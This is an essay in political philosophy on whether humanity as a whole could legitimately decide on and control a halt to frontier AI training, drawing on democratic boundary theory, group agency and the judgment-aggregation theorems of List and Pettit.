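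The nuclear test near the Mexican border is the obvious difficulty for this view. Goodin adds that borders made sense only because people mostly dealt with their neighbours. Living close together made their dealings more frequent, more varied, deeper and more certain, which gave them good reason to decide things jointly. Once people far away affect one another just as much, these reasons no longer support deciding only with neighbours. Song accepts part of this criticism. She would let the other two principles adjust the boundaries, for example by giving some resident non-citizens the vote, as long as this preserved political equality.

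Relying on states for the halt could mean that Washington decides alone, that Washington and Beijing agree, or that governments everywhere negotiate a treaty. Song's argument supports some of these governments better than others. Chinese citizens cannot choose their national leaders in free elections, so a decision by Beijing would not give 1.4 billion people an equal say. If a treaty gave each state one vote, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have the same vote as India.

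| Principle | Who has a claim to a say in the halt | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Existing states, with the United States acting alone | People in the United States | 340 million, or 4% of people alive |
| Existing states, with the United States and China agreeing | People in both countries | 1.75 billion, or 21% |
| All affected | Everyone alive, and perhaps people not yet born | 8.3 billion or more |
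| All subjected, counting every legal duty | Everyone whom a worldwide ban would bind | 8.3 billion |
| All subjected, on Miller's reading | Mainly those who could otherwise train such models | A tiny minority |

The population figures include children, whom nearly all electorates exclude. For this decision, the all-affected principle seems the strongest of the three. A halt on the most capable AI is one of the few questions on which giving everyone a say seems reasonable, so the usual objection to the principle, that it gives everyone a say in everything, is weaker here. The principle establishes only that everyone has a claim, and Miller's objection is still relevant to whether that claim is to a vote or to a fair hearing.

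### Proposals to include the public in decisions about AI

Recent writing on AI mostly starts from the idea that affected people should have a say. *The Right to AI* (2025) notes that AI systems influence who gets loans and university places, and appeals to theories that require decisions affecting the public to include input from those affected. It concludes that citizens must have the right to deliberate on how AI systems use data and on the objectives of their algorithms. But the people affected and the citizens of a given country are different groups. For example, an American company's model can affect a borrower in Nairobi.

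Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count all affected actors as stakeholders, including the public at large. They want collective input throughout the development of an AI system, beginning with whether to build it. Some groups' preferences may deserve more weight than others' at a given stage, and the paper proposes setting those weights democratically too, for instance through a council with expert advisers. This restarts the regress, because somebody has to choose the council. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge such questions but concentrate on how to combine preferences once the participants are known.

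*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "political community deficit" for its objection that no democratic body has the authority to set the principles that govern how AI systems behave. Its main example is the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. It suggests that democratic publics could help draft such documents, though it considers the right mechanism unsettled. A model with users in many countries would need either one constitution that several publics wrote together or a separate one for each.

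Campaigners have made a more modest demand. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Missions Publiques and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab helped launch a Global Coalition for Inclusive AI. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens' perspectives*, everyone affected should be included in discussions about AI, at least through deliberative processes. Such inclusion is closer to the fair hearing Miller recommends than to a vote, and much easier to provide.

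### People not yet born and AI systems

Future people may have more at stake in AI than anyone alive. If births continue at roughly today's rate of 130 million a year, more people will be born in the next 65 years than are alive now.

Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that the principle need not include people who live several generations from now, because nothing we do can affect them. This sounds plainly false, but an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit makes it easier to understand. A large policy such as a halt changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations, different people exist from those who would have existed without it. Someone born then cannot complain that the halt made them worse off, because otherwise they would never have been born. If being affected means being made better or worse off, distant descendants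 may have no claim to a vote.

Even if this is correct, people today might still have a duty to leave a good world behind, whoever ends up living in it. Arrhenius mentions that proxies could represent future generations, as they could represent children and animals. But one proxy might argue against the halt because descendants would want the wealth and medicine that AI could bring, and another might argue for it because they would want less risk of extinction. Nobody can ask the descendants, and choosing between the proxies raises the boundary problem again. The case for giving future people some protection is strongest where a decision is permanent, because they could lift a halt they disliked but could not undo human extinction.

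AI systems would have a different kind of claim if they had interests of their own. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI system with a mind much like an ordinary adult's, made by a company called OpenMind. Emma lives under human laws and institutions but cannot vote, own property or make contracts. OpenMind also stops her from developing political opinions, in case they annoy its customers. If Emma has the same interest in political participation as a human adult, excluding her looks like wrongful disenfranchisement. The all-affected principle would then seem to include her because a halt might prevent OpenMind from improving her, and the all-subjected principle would seem to include her because she has far less freedom to disobey than any citizen.

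No one knows whether any existing AI system has interests. Even if some did, giving each system a vote would be unworkable, because a company could copy a system a million times before an election and train every copy to share the company's views. A right to fair treatment, or to a human representative, would avoid that problem. But if AI systems came to have interests like Emma's, giving humanity exclusive control would mean ruling over others, which would need a justification that controlling a tool does not.

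### Whether a global public must come first

Even if everyone alive had a claim to take part, they could decide together as a public only if they heard one another's arguments, trusted others to accept decisions they disliked, and had institutions to count their views and carry out the result. If everyone spoke in turn for one second each, the debate would last about 263 years, so nearly everyone would have to take part through representatives or small samples of the population.

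Song thinks the obstacles go beyond logistics. People in a global demos would find it harder to follow the issues, feel less able to make a difference and have little solidarity, meaning concern for one another's interests. She cites research that found the highest voter turnout in small countries such as Malta. But the same research found that turnout differs mainly between very small countries and all the others, so it gives little reason to think that a demos of 8 billion would do much worse than one of India's size.

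Other evidence is also inconclusive. One statistical analysis that Song discusses found that larger countries score somewhat higher on a common index of democracy, and the political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi has used such findings to argue that global democracy is unlikely but not impossible. Song replies that the index's standard for democracy is very low, since it rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, long before Swiss women could vote. No study can settle the question directly, because no global democracy has ever existed.

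Theorists also disagree about whether a group needs a shared identity, such as a common culture, before it starts cooperating politically. Miller describes one side as holding that it does, and the other as holding that almost any group can develop enough solidarity by cooperating politically over time. Miller suggests that the answer depends on how much people expect of democracy. If they want decisions to come mainly from reasoned discussion, they will need more solidarity at the start than if they only want to count votes.

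Goodin and Abizadeh want to begin building institutions now, with more international law and bodies that answer to people across borders. Connected by Data's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* applies a similar approach to AI, asking the leaders of new AI governance bodies to create "docking points" where they would have to consider the results of public deliberations around the world. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* instead calls the boundary problem a distraction from thinking about global reform. Miller, too, thinks states can negotiate valuable international rules without putting them under direct democratic control. A treaty could therefore bring about a halt before any global public existed, though governments, not humanity, would have made the decision.

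The history of states gives some support to building institutions first. Many states contain millions of strangers who trust one another partly because they share courts, schools and elections. But those institutions made many decisions over a long time. Miller argues that political equality depends on having many decisions, because people who lose one vote can expect to win others. A global assembly that met only to vote on the halt would give the losing side no later votes to win, and little reason to accept the result.

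## Testing whether humanity is, or could become, an agent

Suppose a global assembly voted for the halt anyway. The vote would be humanity's decision only if humanity could make decisions, as a company can through a vote of its board.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued influentially that an agent must dependably pursue its goals in the light of its beliefs. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) gives the example of a robot that stands fallen cups and bottles upright on a table. The robot detects which objects are on their sides and adjusts its movements to the size and distance of each. A sunflower reliably turns towards the sun, but Pettit does not count it as an agent because it can cope with hardly any variation in its circumstances.

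The robot can make mistakes and still be an agent. It may misjudge what it sees in poor light, or knock a glass to the floor. Humanity's blunders likewise do not disqualify it from being an agent. The harder problem is finding beliefs and goals that belong to humanity as a whole and not just to some of the people in it.

### Pettit's five elements of group agency

A group agent needs flexibility in pursuing its goals. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures for making new plans, which usually determine what it would do in a different situation.

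Members must also acquiesce, which means knowingly playing their own parts and letting others play theirs. They must do this intentionally, unlike ants, which form colonies by instinct, but they need not do it willingly. Someone who takes a job to avoid starving still helps to make up the company.

Members go along with an authorised voice, an idea that Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes. A spokesperson sets the group's position rather than reporting what the group already thinks, as a pollster would. If an AI company's board announces a halt and the staff accept its authority, the announcement itself makes the halt company policy.

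Since few groups want a dictator, most have to form a collective position from their members' views. Majority voting alone is not enough, because it can produce inconsistent answers to connected questions (the discursive dilemma). Pettit suggests that members check each vote against earlier ones and, if they conflict, discuss which to give up. If the members don't agree on this, the group fails as an agent.

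A group with these four elements can make commitments. A person who breaks their word may say that they misread their own mind or later changed it. A group cannot plausibly use the first excuse, because its mind is whatever its authorised voice says it is. It can give up the second by promising not to change its mind, if keeping that promise is worth enough to it. Such commitments are essential for a halt, because each government would want assurances from the others.

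Pettit counts companies and states as group agents. The table applies his elements to them, to the United Nations and to humanity.

| Element | AI company | State | United Nations | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible pursuit of goals | Yes | Yes | Partly, since a veto can block the Security Council | No shared procedure for making plans |
| Acquiescence of members | Yes | Mostly | Yes, but its members are states | No organisation to go along with |
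| Authorised voice | The board | The government | Several bodies with different powers | None |
| Means of keeping the voice consistent | Directors can revisit decisions | Cabinets, parliaments and courts | Weak, since its bodies can disagree | None |
| Ability to make commitments | Contracts | Treaties | Agreements within its mandate | Nobody can promise on its behalf |

The United Nations comes closest to a worldwide agent, but it is made up of governments. If it adopted a halt, the decision would belong to the organisation and perhaps to its member states. It would be humanity's decision only if people everywhere had authorised those governments to speak for them, and many have had no chance to do so.

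Pettit's account also distinguishes group agents from networks such as the bond market. When a government borrows recklessly, investors demand higher interest because each is trying to make money or avoid losing it. Politicians talk about what the market wants, but the investors have not agreed to a common plan, and nobody can promise a finance minister that the market will stay calm. Competition between AI companies can likewise push all of them to train larger models, even if no group agent chose that result.

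### Shared intentions and a single point of view

Other philosophers do not require as much formal organisation. Michael Bratman explains joint action in terms of each person's intentions. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) sets out a version of his account that Pettit uses. In this version, people jointly intend to do something if each intends that they do it together, each intends to play their part, each does so because they believe the others have similar intentions, and all of this is common knowledge. The rescuers on the beach meet these conditions, but the world's population does not meet them for a halt, because many people do not want one and those who do have little idea what most others intend.

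Margaret Gilbert holds that people become a "plural subject" when they jointly commit themselves to something. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Wringe finds it implausible that the world's population has the readiness for joint action that her account requires. Wringe also points out, in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, that such accounts are mostly meant for small groups that can talk face to face. So although these accounts require less structure, they are no easier for humanity to satisfy.

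Carol Rovane's view is more demanding than Pettit's. She identifies an agent with a rational point of view, meaning a set of thoughts that together form the proper basis for deliberation. Both groups and individual people have to work to unify their thoughts in this way. When people achieve this unity as a group, they usually lose some of it in their own lives, because part of their thinking now belongs to the group. A diplomat, for example, might reason entirely from her government's point of view during the day and from her own in the evening.

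By Rovane's standard, humanity would be an agent only if people did some of their thinking from a single point of view that took in everyone's relevant reasons. A world government might not meet this standard, because its officials could share a point of view while most citizens merely obeyed them. The agent would then be the government, not humanity. Pettit's account is more useful for judging political claims, because one can check whether a body has procedures and a recognised voice. Rovane's is useful because it shows that a body can have both and still include very little of what the people under it think.

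### How humanity could become an agent

The idea that humanity could become an agent faces what philosophers call the bootstrapping objection. Making oneself into an agent seems to be an action, and only agents can act, so a group would have to be an agent already before it could become one.

Wringe replies that if the argument were sound, no group agent could exist unless it had always existed. But individuals create companies by adopting rules for making decisions, without needing the company to take part. In the same way, individuals and governments could set up a body to act for humanity before humanity was an agent.

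Townsend accepts that people can share a purpose before they form a group agent. In his example, a television station surveys its viewers and finds that most want Olympic diving to replace one of two programmes, but that for each programme, a majority wants to keep it. The station has to resolve this contradiction until the viewers buy the station, and then they have to resolve it themselves. Likewise, contradictory opinions about AI around the world need not be a problem for anyone until people have to act on them together.

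But Townsend doubts that people can jointly intend the next step, which is to make the group itself rational. In his view, anyone who reasons for a group acts as part of its machinery and not as an agent in their own right. He compares making the group rational to discovering a partner's affair completely by accident, which one can hope for but not intend, because playing an active part would defeat the hope. Pettit answers that members need only act jointly to set up procedures, which then make the group rational. Townsend objects that using such procedures to reason is already something the group does.

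Pettit's argument is more convincing. A founder who signs a company's rules can foresee being outvoted and still intend to comply, and none of this has to be accidental. Townsend tentatively suggests that groups become agents partly because others recognise them as agents. This fits states, which seek recognition from other states. Humanity has no outsiders to recognise it, so unless AI systems came to count as outsiders, recognition would have to come from its own members.

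According to *What 'We'?* (Lawford-Smith 2015), becoming an agent requires somebody to set compatible goals and a procedure for assigning roles, at least two people to let the results guide their own decisions, and somebody to assign the roles. Three friends could easily meet these conditions, but the agent they created would have only three members. For humanity itself to be the agent, nearly everyone would have to cooperate.

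Wringe suggests that the world's population might acquire a decision-making structure through a world state or a worldwide federation, though he does not claim that either would be good. List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009), in *Can there be a global demos?*, also use agency to consider whether there could be a global people, with problems such as climate change and infectious disease in mind.

Conquest might also turn humanity into an agent, because people can acquiesce unwillingly. If everyone obeyed a single world ruler, the ruler could direct them all towards consistent goals. Pettit notes that one might describe this as a powerful individual using other people, not as a group agent. Even if it did count as a group agent, the people who obeyed would have no part in its decisions. Agency may therefore be necessary for joint direction, the sense of control in which humanity as a whole decides,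 but it is not sufficient.

### Duties of humanity as a whole

Philosophers have argued about whether humanity can have duties, such as a duty to end poverty or limit climate change. The dispute bears on control of AI because most of them accept that "ought" implies "can". If humanity cannot act as a whole, it has no duty to halt AI training and no control over whether a halt happens.

Wringe holds that humanity can have duties without being an agent. Somebody must be able to act on a claim about duty, but this need not be whoever has the duty. For example, if small children ought not to make a lot of noise in a theatre, their parents must act on that. Wringe also considers the view that in 1945 the German people had a duty to hold Nazi officials legally liable. No individual could do that alone, and arguably no German body existed that could, but individuals could help to create a state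 with a just legal system. Similarly, if humanity had a duty to halt AI training, individuals might have duties to help build institutions that could halt it.

In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher (2013) objects that nobody can have a duty to ensure that someone else does something. Parents can have a duty to teach their children to be quiet, but not to guarantee that they are. But she thinks people can hold duties jointly without forming a group agent. In her example, five strangers come upon a car crash. Two secure the site, one calls for help, and two free the driver and give first aid. None could have saved the driver alone, but they had a duty to do it together because they could agree on a goal and expect one another to help.

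Schwenkenbecher does not extend this to all humans, because she thinks they are in fact unable to form a joint goal and contribute to it. She calls this limit empirical rather than conceptual, so better means of coordination could in principle remove it. Her more lasting worry is that once people create an institution that is a group agent, no individual can ensure that it does what its founders wanted. For example, a body set up to enforce a halt might vote to lift it.

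Lawford-Smith goes further and argues that only agents can have duties. In one of her examples, you and two friends find a broken-down car that will move only if all three of you push, and your friends refuse. You have no duty to push alone. Telling an unorganised "we" to act often gives nobody an instruction they can follow, so she prefers to say that individuals should become more ready to respond to one another or should build groups that can act. Her practical advice is close to Wringe's, but they disagree about whether humanity has a duty of its own before it is organised.

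Wringe's later defence relies on a different meaning of "can". Suppose a boat is sinking near the shore. If all the passengers who can swim jump out, the crew can bring the others to land. There is no time to organise, and no single swimmer's jump would be enough. If the swimmers all stay aboard and the others drown, they cannot excuse themselves by saying that they could not have saved the others. Together the swimmers could have done so, even though they were not a group agent.

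Lawford-Smith offers a harder case. She argues that German soldiers in 1940 could not have launched a coup against Hitler, because they distrusted one another too much to coordinate. Wringe replies that they might still have stopped him if each had tried in the right way. The engineers at the world's leading AI companies are in a similar position. If all of them stayed at home tomorrow, training would soon stop. By Wringe's standard they can stop it, but by Lawford-Smith's they cannot unless they have some way to coordinate.

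### Whether control can belong to a group that is not an agent

Control requires the ability to produce a result reliably, not only when everyone happens to do the right thing. Lawford-Smith imagines a cattle farm that closes because illness, travel and gifts of food happen to keep many of its customers away in the same month. The customers caused the closure, but only by chance. She notes that if such results count as a group's actions, then a group can act without having control.

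Groups that are not agents can sometimes act reliably. Lawford-Smith describes prisoners in forced-labour camps who are all prepared to die for freedom. They cannot communicate, but a single act of defiance could set off an uprising, because everyone shares the goal and knows what to do. She suggests that such people might count as a group agent, with shared norms replacing leaders and formal procedures. Either way, they have something close to control over whether an uprising begins.

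A halt meets neither condition for this. People disagree about whether to have one, and their roles would differ greatly, with legislators writing rules, chip makers tracking sales and inspectors visiting data centres. The group would also need a way to decide when to lift the halt. So a group that is not an agent might control a simple outcome that nearly everyone wants, but it probably could not control a halt that needs enforcement and periodic review.

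Wringe's argument gives better support to potential control, the weaker claim that people could still come to set the course jointly. He denies that this requires people to believe in a workable plan. The philosopher Felix Pinkert has proposed a condition of this kind, that members of a group must believe their own steps are needed for the result. Wringe's counterexample is a group of rescuers who save a whole drowning crew one person at a time, although none of them believed at the start that they could save everyone. He adds that if belief were necessary, people could escape their duties by spreading pessimism. So widespread doubt that the world could agree to a halt does not prove that it can't, but such doubt may make agreement less likely, which counts against reliable control.

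Chin and colleagues describe control at the scale of humanity as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. This definition does not strictly require humanity to be an agent, but in practice a group needs some way to decide which goals to adopt and when to drop them. A group with reliable procedures for doing so already has much of what Pettit means by a group agent.

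### Ord's perspective of humanity

Some writers treat humanity as an agent while admitting that it is not really one. The philosopher Toby Ord made the "perspective of humanity" a major theme of a book on threats to humanity's future and discussed it in a 2019 talk. His 2020 essay *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* compares the species to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years, and humanity is around 200,000 years old. Like a teenager, it is rapidly gaining strength but neglects long-term harms.

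Ord acknowledges that "humanity is not a coherent agent" because people disagree, compete and struggle to act together. But he says the same is true of all collective agents, and people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. This defence overlooks the fact that companies and countries, unlike humanity, have procedures for reaching decisions despite their disagreements.

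His idea of humanity is also unusually broad. It includes the hundred billion people who came before us and all future generations. None of them can vote or agree to anything, so living people could at most act on their behalf.

The comparison is still useful for Ord's purpose, which is to ask what people could achieve together and what responsibilities they share. Those questions require only that people could cooperate. His example is the eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization coordinated and national health services largely carried out. The organisation and the governments were group agents even though humanity was not. Ord's claim that "we can pull back from the brink if we choose" is easier to defend if it means that people could organise themselves to do so, because humanity is not already an agent that can choose.

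### Why an AI summary of opinion is not a decision

A language model can already combine many people's written opinions into one statement. A future system might do so for billions of people, which might seem to give humanity a voice without a world government. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) examines such systems and proposes one that would prompt people to reflect on their views in private, then summarise where they agree and disagree. Revel and Pénigaud think this could help a society understand itself, but they insist that its results are "not the judgements of a *collective agent*".

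They contrast it with a citizens' assembly, in which a varied sample of the public meets to discuss an issue, sometimes over several months. The members form bonds, come to see themselves as a group and take responsibility for their proposals. People who separately type their opinions into an AI system don't form such a group. A statement about AI training might describe their views accurately, but none of them would have agreed to act on it or answer for it.

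Pettit's account leads to the same conclusion, because it takes an authorised voice, not a summary of people's opinions, to settle what a group will do. If a system correctly reported that 64% of the world's people wanted a halt, that would not mean humanity had adopted one.

People could in principle agree to treat the system's output as their authorised voice. Revel and Pénigaud oppose this, partly because voters could not check whether the system had given everyone's views equal weight. They also argue that language models cannot be held accountable and cannot speak with the single, consistent voice that others expect from a group agent. More capable models may become more consistent, but that would not make them accountable, and billions of people would still have to accept the output as their own decision.

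## Checking whether individual judgments can form one consistent view

Even if billions of people accepted a procedure as expressing their collective view, it would have to combine their answers to connected questions into one consistent set. Courts with several judges face the same task on a small scale. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager imagined three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The first judge thinks both conditions hold. The second thinks the contract was valid but sees no breach. The third thinks the contract was not valid, but that the defendant's behaviour would have breached it if it had been.

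If the judges vote directly on liability (conclusion-based voting), the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on each condition separately and derive the outcome from the results (premise-based voting), both conditions pass by two to one, so the defendant is legally liable. Legal scholars call this conflict the doctrinal paradox.

### The same conflict over a halt

Suppose the world's people form three equal blocs, and all three accept the rule that training should halt if and only if the next model is dangerous and a halt is enforceable.

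| | Is the next model dangerous? | Is a halt enforceable? | Should the world halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. Two-thirds of people think the model is dangerous, two-thirds think a halt would work, and everyone agrees that a halt would be justified if both were true, yet two-thirds oppose one. A campaigner could quote the first two results as the world's opinion, an AI company could quote the last, and both would be accurate.

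Pettit saw that any group that reasons together can face this problem. Deliberative democrats want public reasoning to guide decisions, and Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* asks whether they should have people vote on the premises or on the conclusion. Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) explains that Pettit also moved attention from the clash between two voting methods to the contradiction among all the propositions the group accepts. This contradiction, called the discursive dilemma, arises whether or not anyone has sorted the propositions into premises and conclusions.

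Majority judgments can also be inconsistent when either of two reasons would be enough to justify a decision. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the accused was forced to confess. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives a starker example, in which all the legislators want to protect a natural habitat but a majority rejects each proposed reason.

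A halt could win unanimous support in the same way, if one bloc feared engineered pandemics, another mass unemployment and another an AI takeover. The blocs would then have trouble agreeing on what evidence would justify lifting it, because evidence that reassured one might have no bearing on what the other two feared.

Such conflicts can arise at many levels of support. If 60% of people think the model is dangerous, 60% think a halt is enforceable, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% accept both. A majority vote would then accept each premise but reject the halt. List calculates that if everyone has the same independent chance of accepting each of two premises, the conflict becomes almost certain in a large population when that chance is between 50% and about 71%. With four premises, the upper limit is about 84%. For example, if four unrelated conditions for a halt each had 80%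 support, only about 41% of people would accept all four. But opinions about AI are probably related. People who fear a model may also be more likely to believe that a halt is enforceable, which would make the conflict less common.

### List and Pettit's theorem

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that a very wide range of rules besides majority voting must also fail on connected questions.

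Their theorem concerns a group of two or more people who have to judge a set of propositions, called the agenda. The agenda must include at least two basic propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. P could be "the next model is dangerous" and Q "a halt is enforceable". Since everyone accepts the rule for a halt, "P and Q" then amounts to "the world should halt". Agendas that use "or" instead of "and" lead to a similar result.

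List and Pettit assume that each person's judgments are rational in three respects, and they require the same of the group's judgments.

- Completeness: for every proposition on the agenda, they accept either it or its negation.
- Consistency: they never accept both a proposition and its negation.
- Deductive closure: they accept every proposition on the agenda that follows logically from others they accept.

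The aggregation rule has to meet three further conditions.

- Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap views with one another, so nobody's judgment has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on people's answers on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

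The theorem is that no aggregation rule can meet all three conditions and always produce complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments for the group.

The proof is short. Anonymity means that the result depends on how many people accept a proposition, not on who they are. Systematicity means that a given number of supporters has the same effect for every proposition. So if two propositions have equal support, the group must accept both or neither.

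If the group has an even number of members, half of them may accept "P and Q" while the other half accept its negation. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

If a group has an odd number of people, three of them can hold the views of the three blocs: one accepts both P and Q, one accepts only P, and one accepts only Q. Everyone else is paired so that one person in each pair accepts both propositions and the other accepts neither. In a group of five, P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" each have three supporters. Each extra pair adds one supporter to each, so the totals stay equal however large the group is, and the group must accept all three propositions or none.

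If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q", which contradicts the negation it has also accepted. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the negation. Deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which contradicts its rejection of P.

This argument applies whatever level of support a proposition needs. A rule requiring two-thirds support or unanimity would, like majority voting, meet the three conditions, so it would also fail to give complete and rational judgments in some cases.

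### What each way out would cost humanity

Groups manage to hold fairly consistent views because, according to List and Pettit, they give up at least one of the six requirements. List and Pettit consider four of the resulting strategies workable and two not really feasible.

One workable strategy is to give up universal domain by bringing members' views closer together. List showed that this can work even when people disagree on the answers. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. Their views are then unidimensionally aligned. The person in the middle is always in the majority, so the majority's judgments match that person's and are consistent.

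The three blocs cannot form such a line because each is alone in its answer to one of the questions, so all three would have to stand at the line's two ends. If bloc C came to doubt that a halt was enforceable, the order A, B, C would work. The majority would then share bloc B's view that the model is dangerous but a halt should not go ahead because nobody could enforce it.

Discussion might create this kind of alignment, although List and Pettit also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on how groups polarise. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) suggests that expert panels may be more homogeneous than large and diverse electorates. The world's population is the largest and most diverse electorate possible. Its opinions on AI might happen to align, but no procedure for humanity could rely on that.

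Giving up anonymity means letting some person or small body settle the group's judgments. Company directors often have this authority, though shareholders can revolt. A milder version at the global level would be a court that ruled only when majority votes conflicted, and whose rulings could be appealed. But in the case of the three blocs, this court would decide whether the halt went ahead, so a few people would still make the main decision.

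#### Putting some questions first

A group can instead give up systematicity and treat some questions as more basic than others. Premise-based voting does this, and it would lead the three blocs to adopt a halt that two-thirds of people oppose. The method gives consistent results as long as the premises are logically independent, but people have to agree on which propositions are the premises. For example, someone who is sure that the model is dangerous and equally sure that a halt would be wrong may conclude that a halt must be unenforceable.

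List describes a general version of the method, in which the group takes questions one at a time and accepts the majority's answer unless its earlier answers imply a different one. Whoever chooses the order of the questions can therefore choose the result. The three blocs could end up with any of three positions without anyone changing their mind.

| Questions that come first | Answer that then follows | Position of the world |
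|---|---|---|
| Dangerous? Enforceable? | The world should halt | Halt |
| Dangerous? Should the world halt? | A halt is not enforceable | No halt, because it would not work |
| Enforceable? Should the world halt? | The model is not dangerous | No halt, because there is no need |

Premise-based voting can even approve a decision that every voter opposes. List and Pettit describe employees who are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They should do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so premise-based voting approves the sacrifice. If the rule for a halt also required the resulting losses to be bearable, premise-based voting could likewise impose a halt that nobody in the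 world supported.

Mongin reports a theorem that makes this hard to fix when people also vote on the rule linking the premises to the conclusion. In the contract case, a method that settles each premise separately can then guarantee to respect unanimous votes only if one person dictates the answers on the premises. Judges avoid this result if they take the law as given. People worldwide probably would not take the rule for a halt as given, since some would want a halt even if enforcement were poor, and others would oppose one whatever the danger.

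#### Requiring more than a majority

A group that gives up completeness can leave some questions unanswered. It might accept a proposition only if more than (k − 1)/k of its members do, where k is the number of propositions to be settled, counting each proposition and its negation as one. For the three questions about the halt, k = 3, so more than two-thirds of the members must accept a proposition.

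If a group accepts only propositions that more than two-thirds of its members accept, any three accepted propositions will be consistent with one another. Fewer than one-third of members reject each proposition, so those who reject at least one of the three cannot include everyone. At least one member therefore accepts all three, and since that member's judgments are consistent, the three propositions are too.

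Among the three blocs, every majority is exactly two-thirds, which is not enough. The world would have no position on whether the model is dangerous, whether a halt is enforceable or whether to impose one. Training would continue in the meantime, so the rule would favour the companies, though it looks neutral. With 8.3 billion people taking part, about 2.8 billion could block any answer. List thinks bodies with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, may accept this risk of stalemate.

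Even when clear majorities accept each premise, a majority may not accept the conclusion that follows. If 70% of people thought the model was dangerous and 70% thought a halt was enforceable, the world would accept both premises, but as few as 40% might support a halt. The world could adopt the halt anyway, which gives up systematicity, or decline to draw the conclusion, which gives up deductive closure.

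In the later proofs that List reviews, a group may leave questions open but must accept whatever follows from its other judgments. For many agendas, and under conditions similar to those above, only oligarchies meet these requirements. An oligarchy has a fixed decisive coalition, and the group accepts a judgment exactly when every member of that coalition accepts it, whatever others want. If nobody has special status, the coalition must include everyone, so any one person on Earth could block a judgment.

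List and Pettit reject the strategies of giving up consistency and giving up deductive closure. Without consistency, the world could decide both to halt training and not to halt it. Without deductive closure, it could accept both premises and the rule for a halt without accepting the conclusion. In either case, the engineers at AI companies would not know whether to halt training.

#### Asking fewer questions

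List also considers putting fewer propositions to a vote. If people vote only on whether to halt, and not on their reasons, the result cannot contradict any other vote. The theorem would therefore not apply to a single worldwide referendum on that question.

Governing usually involves more than one vote. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September they have to decide whether to cut other spending, and their earlier votes limit their options. A world assembly could likewise vote one year that new models are dangerous and the next year, with a different majority, that inspectors could enforce a ban. By the time it voted on a halt, its earlier votes would already commit it to one. A halt adopted without agreed reasons would run into the same difficulty later, when people argued about exemptions and when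 to lift it.

### Weaker conditions and insincere votes

Systematicity is the easiest of the theorem's conditions to challenge. List and Pettit call it demanding, and Mongin sees little in its favor except that many voting rules satisfy it. Later theorems therefore often use a weaker condition, independence. It still requires the group's answer on each proposition to depend only on people's answers on that proposition, but it allows different thresholds for different propositions. A world assembly could, for instance, require a simple majority to judge a model dangerous and a three-quarters majority to judge a halt enforceable.

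This extra freedom does not help much. Several researchers have proved that if an agenda has enough logical connections, the only rule that satisfies universal domain and independence, respects unanimous judgments and always gives complete and consistent results is a dictatorship. The contract case has enough connections if the judges also vote on the law. If everyone takes the law as given, an odd but non-dictatorial rule also meets these conditions. The group could answer no to every question unless all its members say yes. One person in 8.3 billion could then make it the world's official view that a dangerous model was safe, by answering no when asked whether it was dangerous. Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about preferences has a similar form.

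The argument for keeping independence is that it limits manipulation. Dietrich (2006) shows in *Judgment aggregation* how a chair can reverse a result by rewording the questions. In his example, most of a cabinet's ministers think the government can afford a deficit, but most oppose spending more on education. A chair who wants the extra spending can avoid a direct vote on it by having ministers vote on whether the government can afford a deficit and on whether, if it can, it should spend more on education. Both proposals pass, and together they imply the spending. Dietrich proved that for almost any agenda, the only rules safe from every such trick are dictatorships and rules that give the same result whatever people think.

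Voters can also manipulate the result by misreporting their judgments. Under premise-based voting, the three blocs would adopt a halt if they answered honestly. But bloc B opposes the halt and can stop it by claiming to think the model is safe. Bloc C can do the same by claiming that a halt would be unenforceable.

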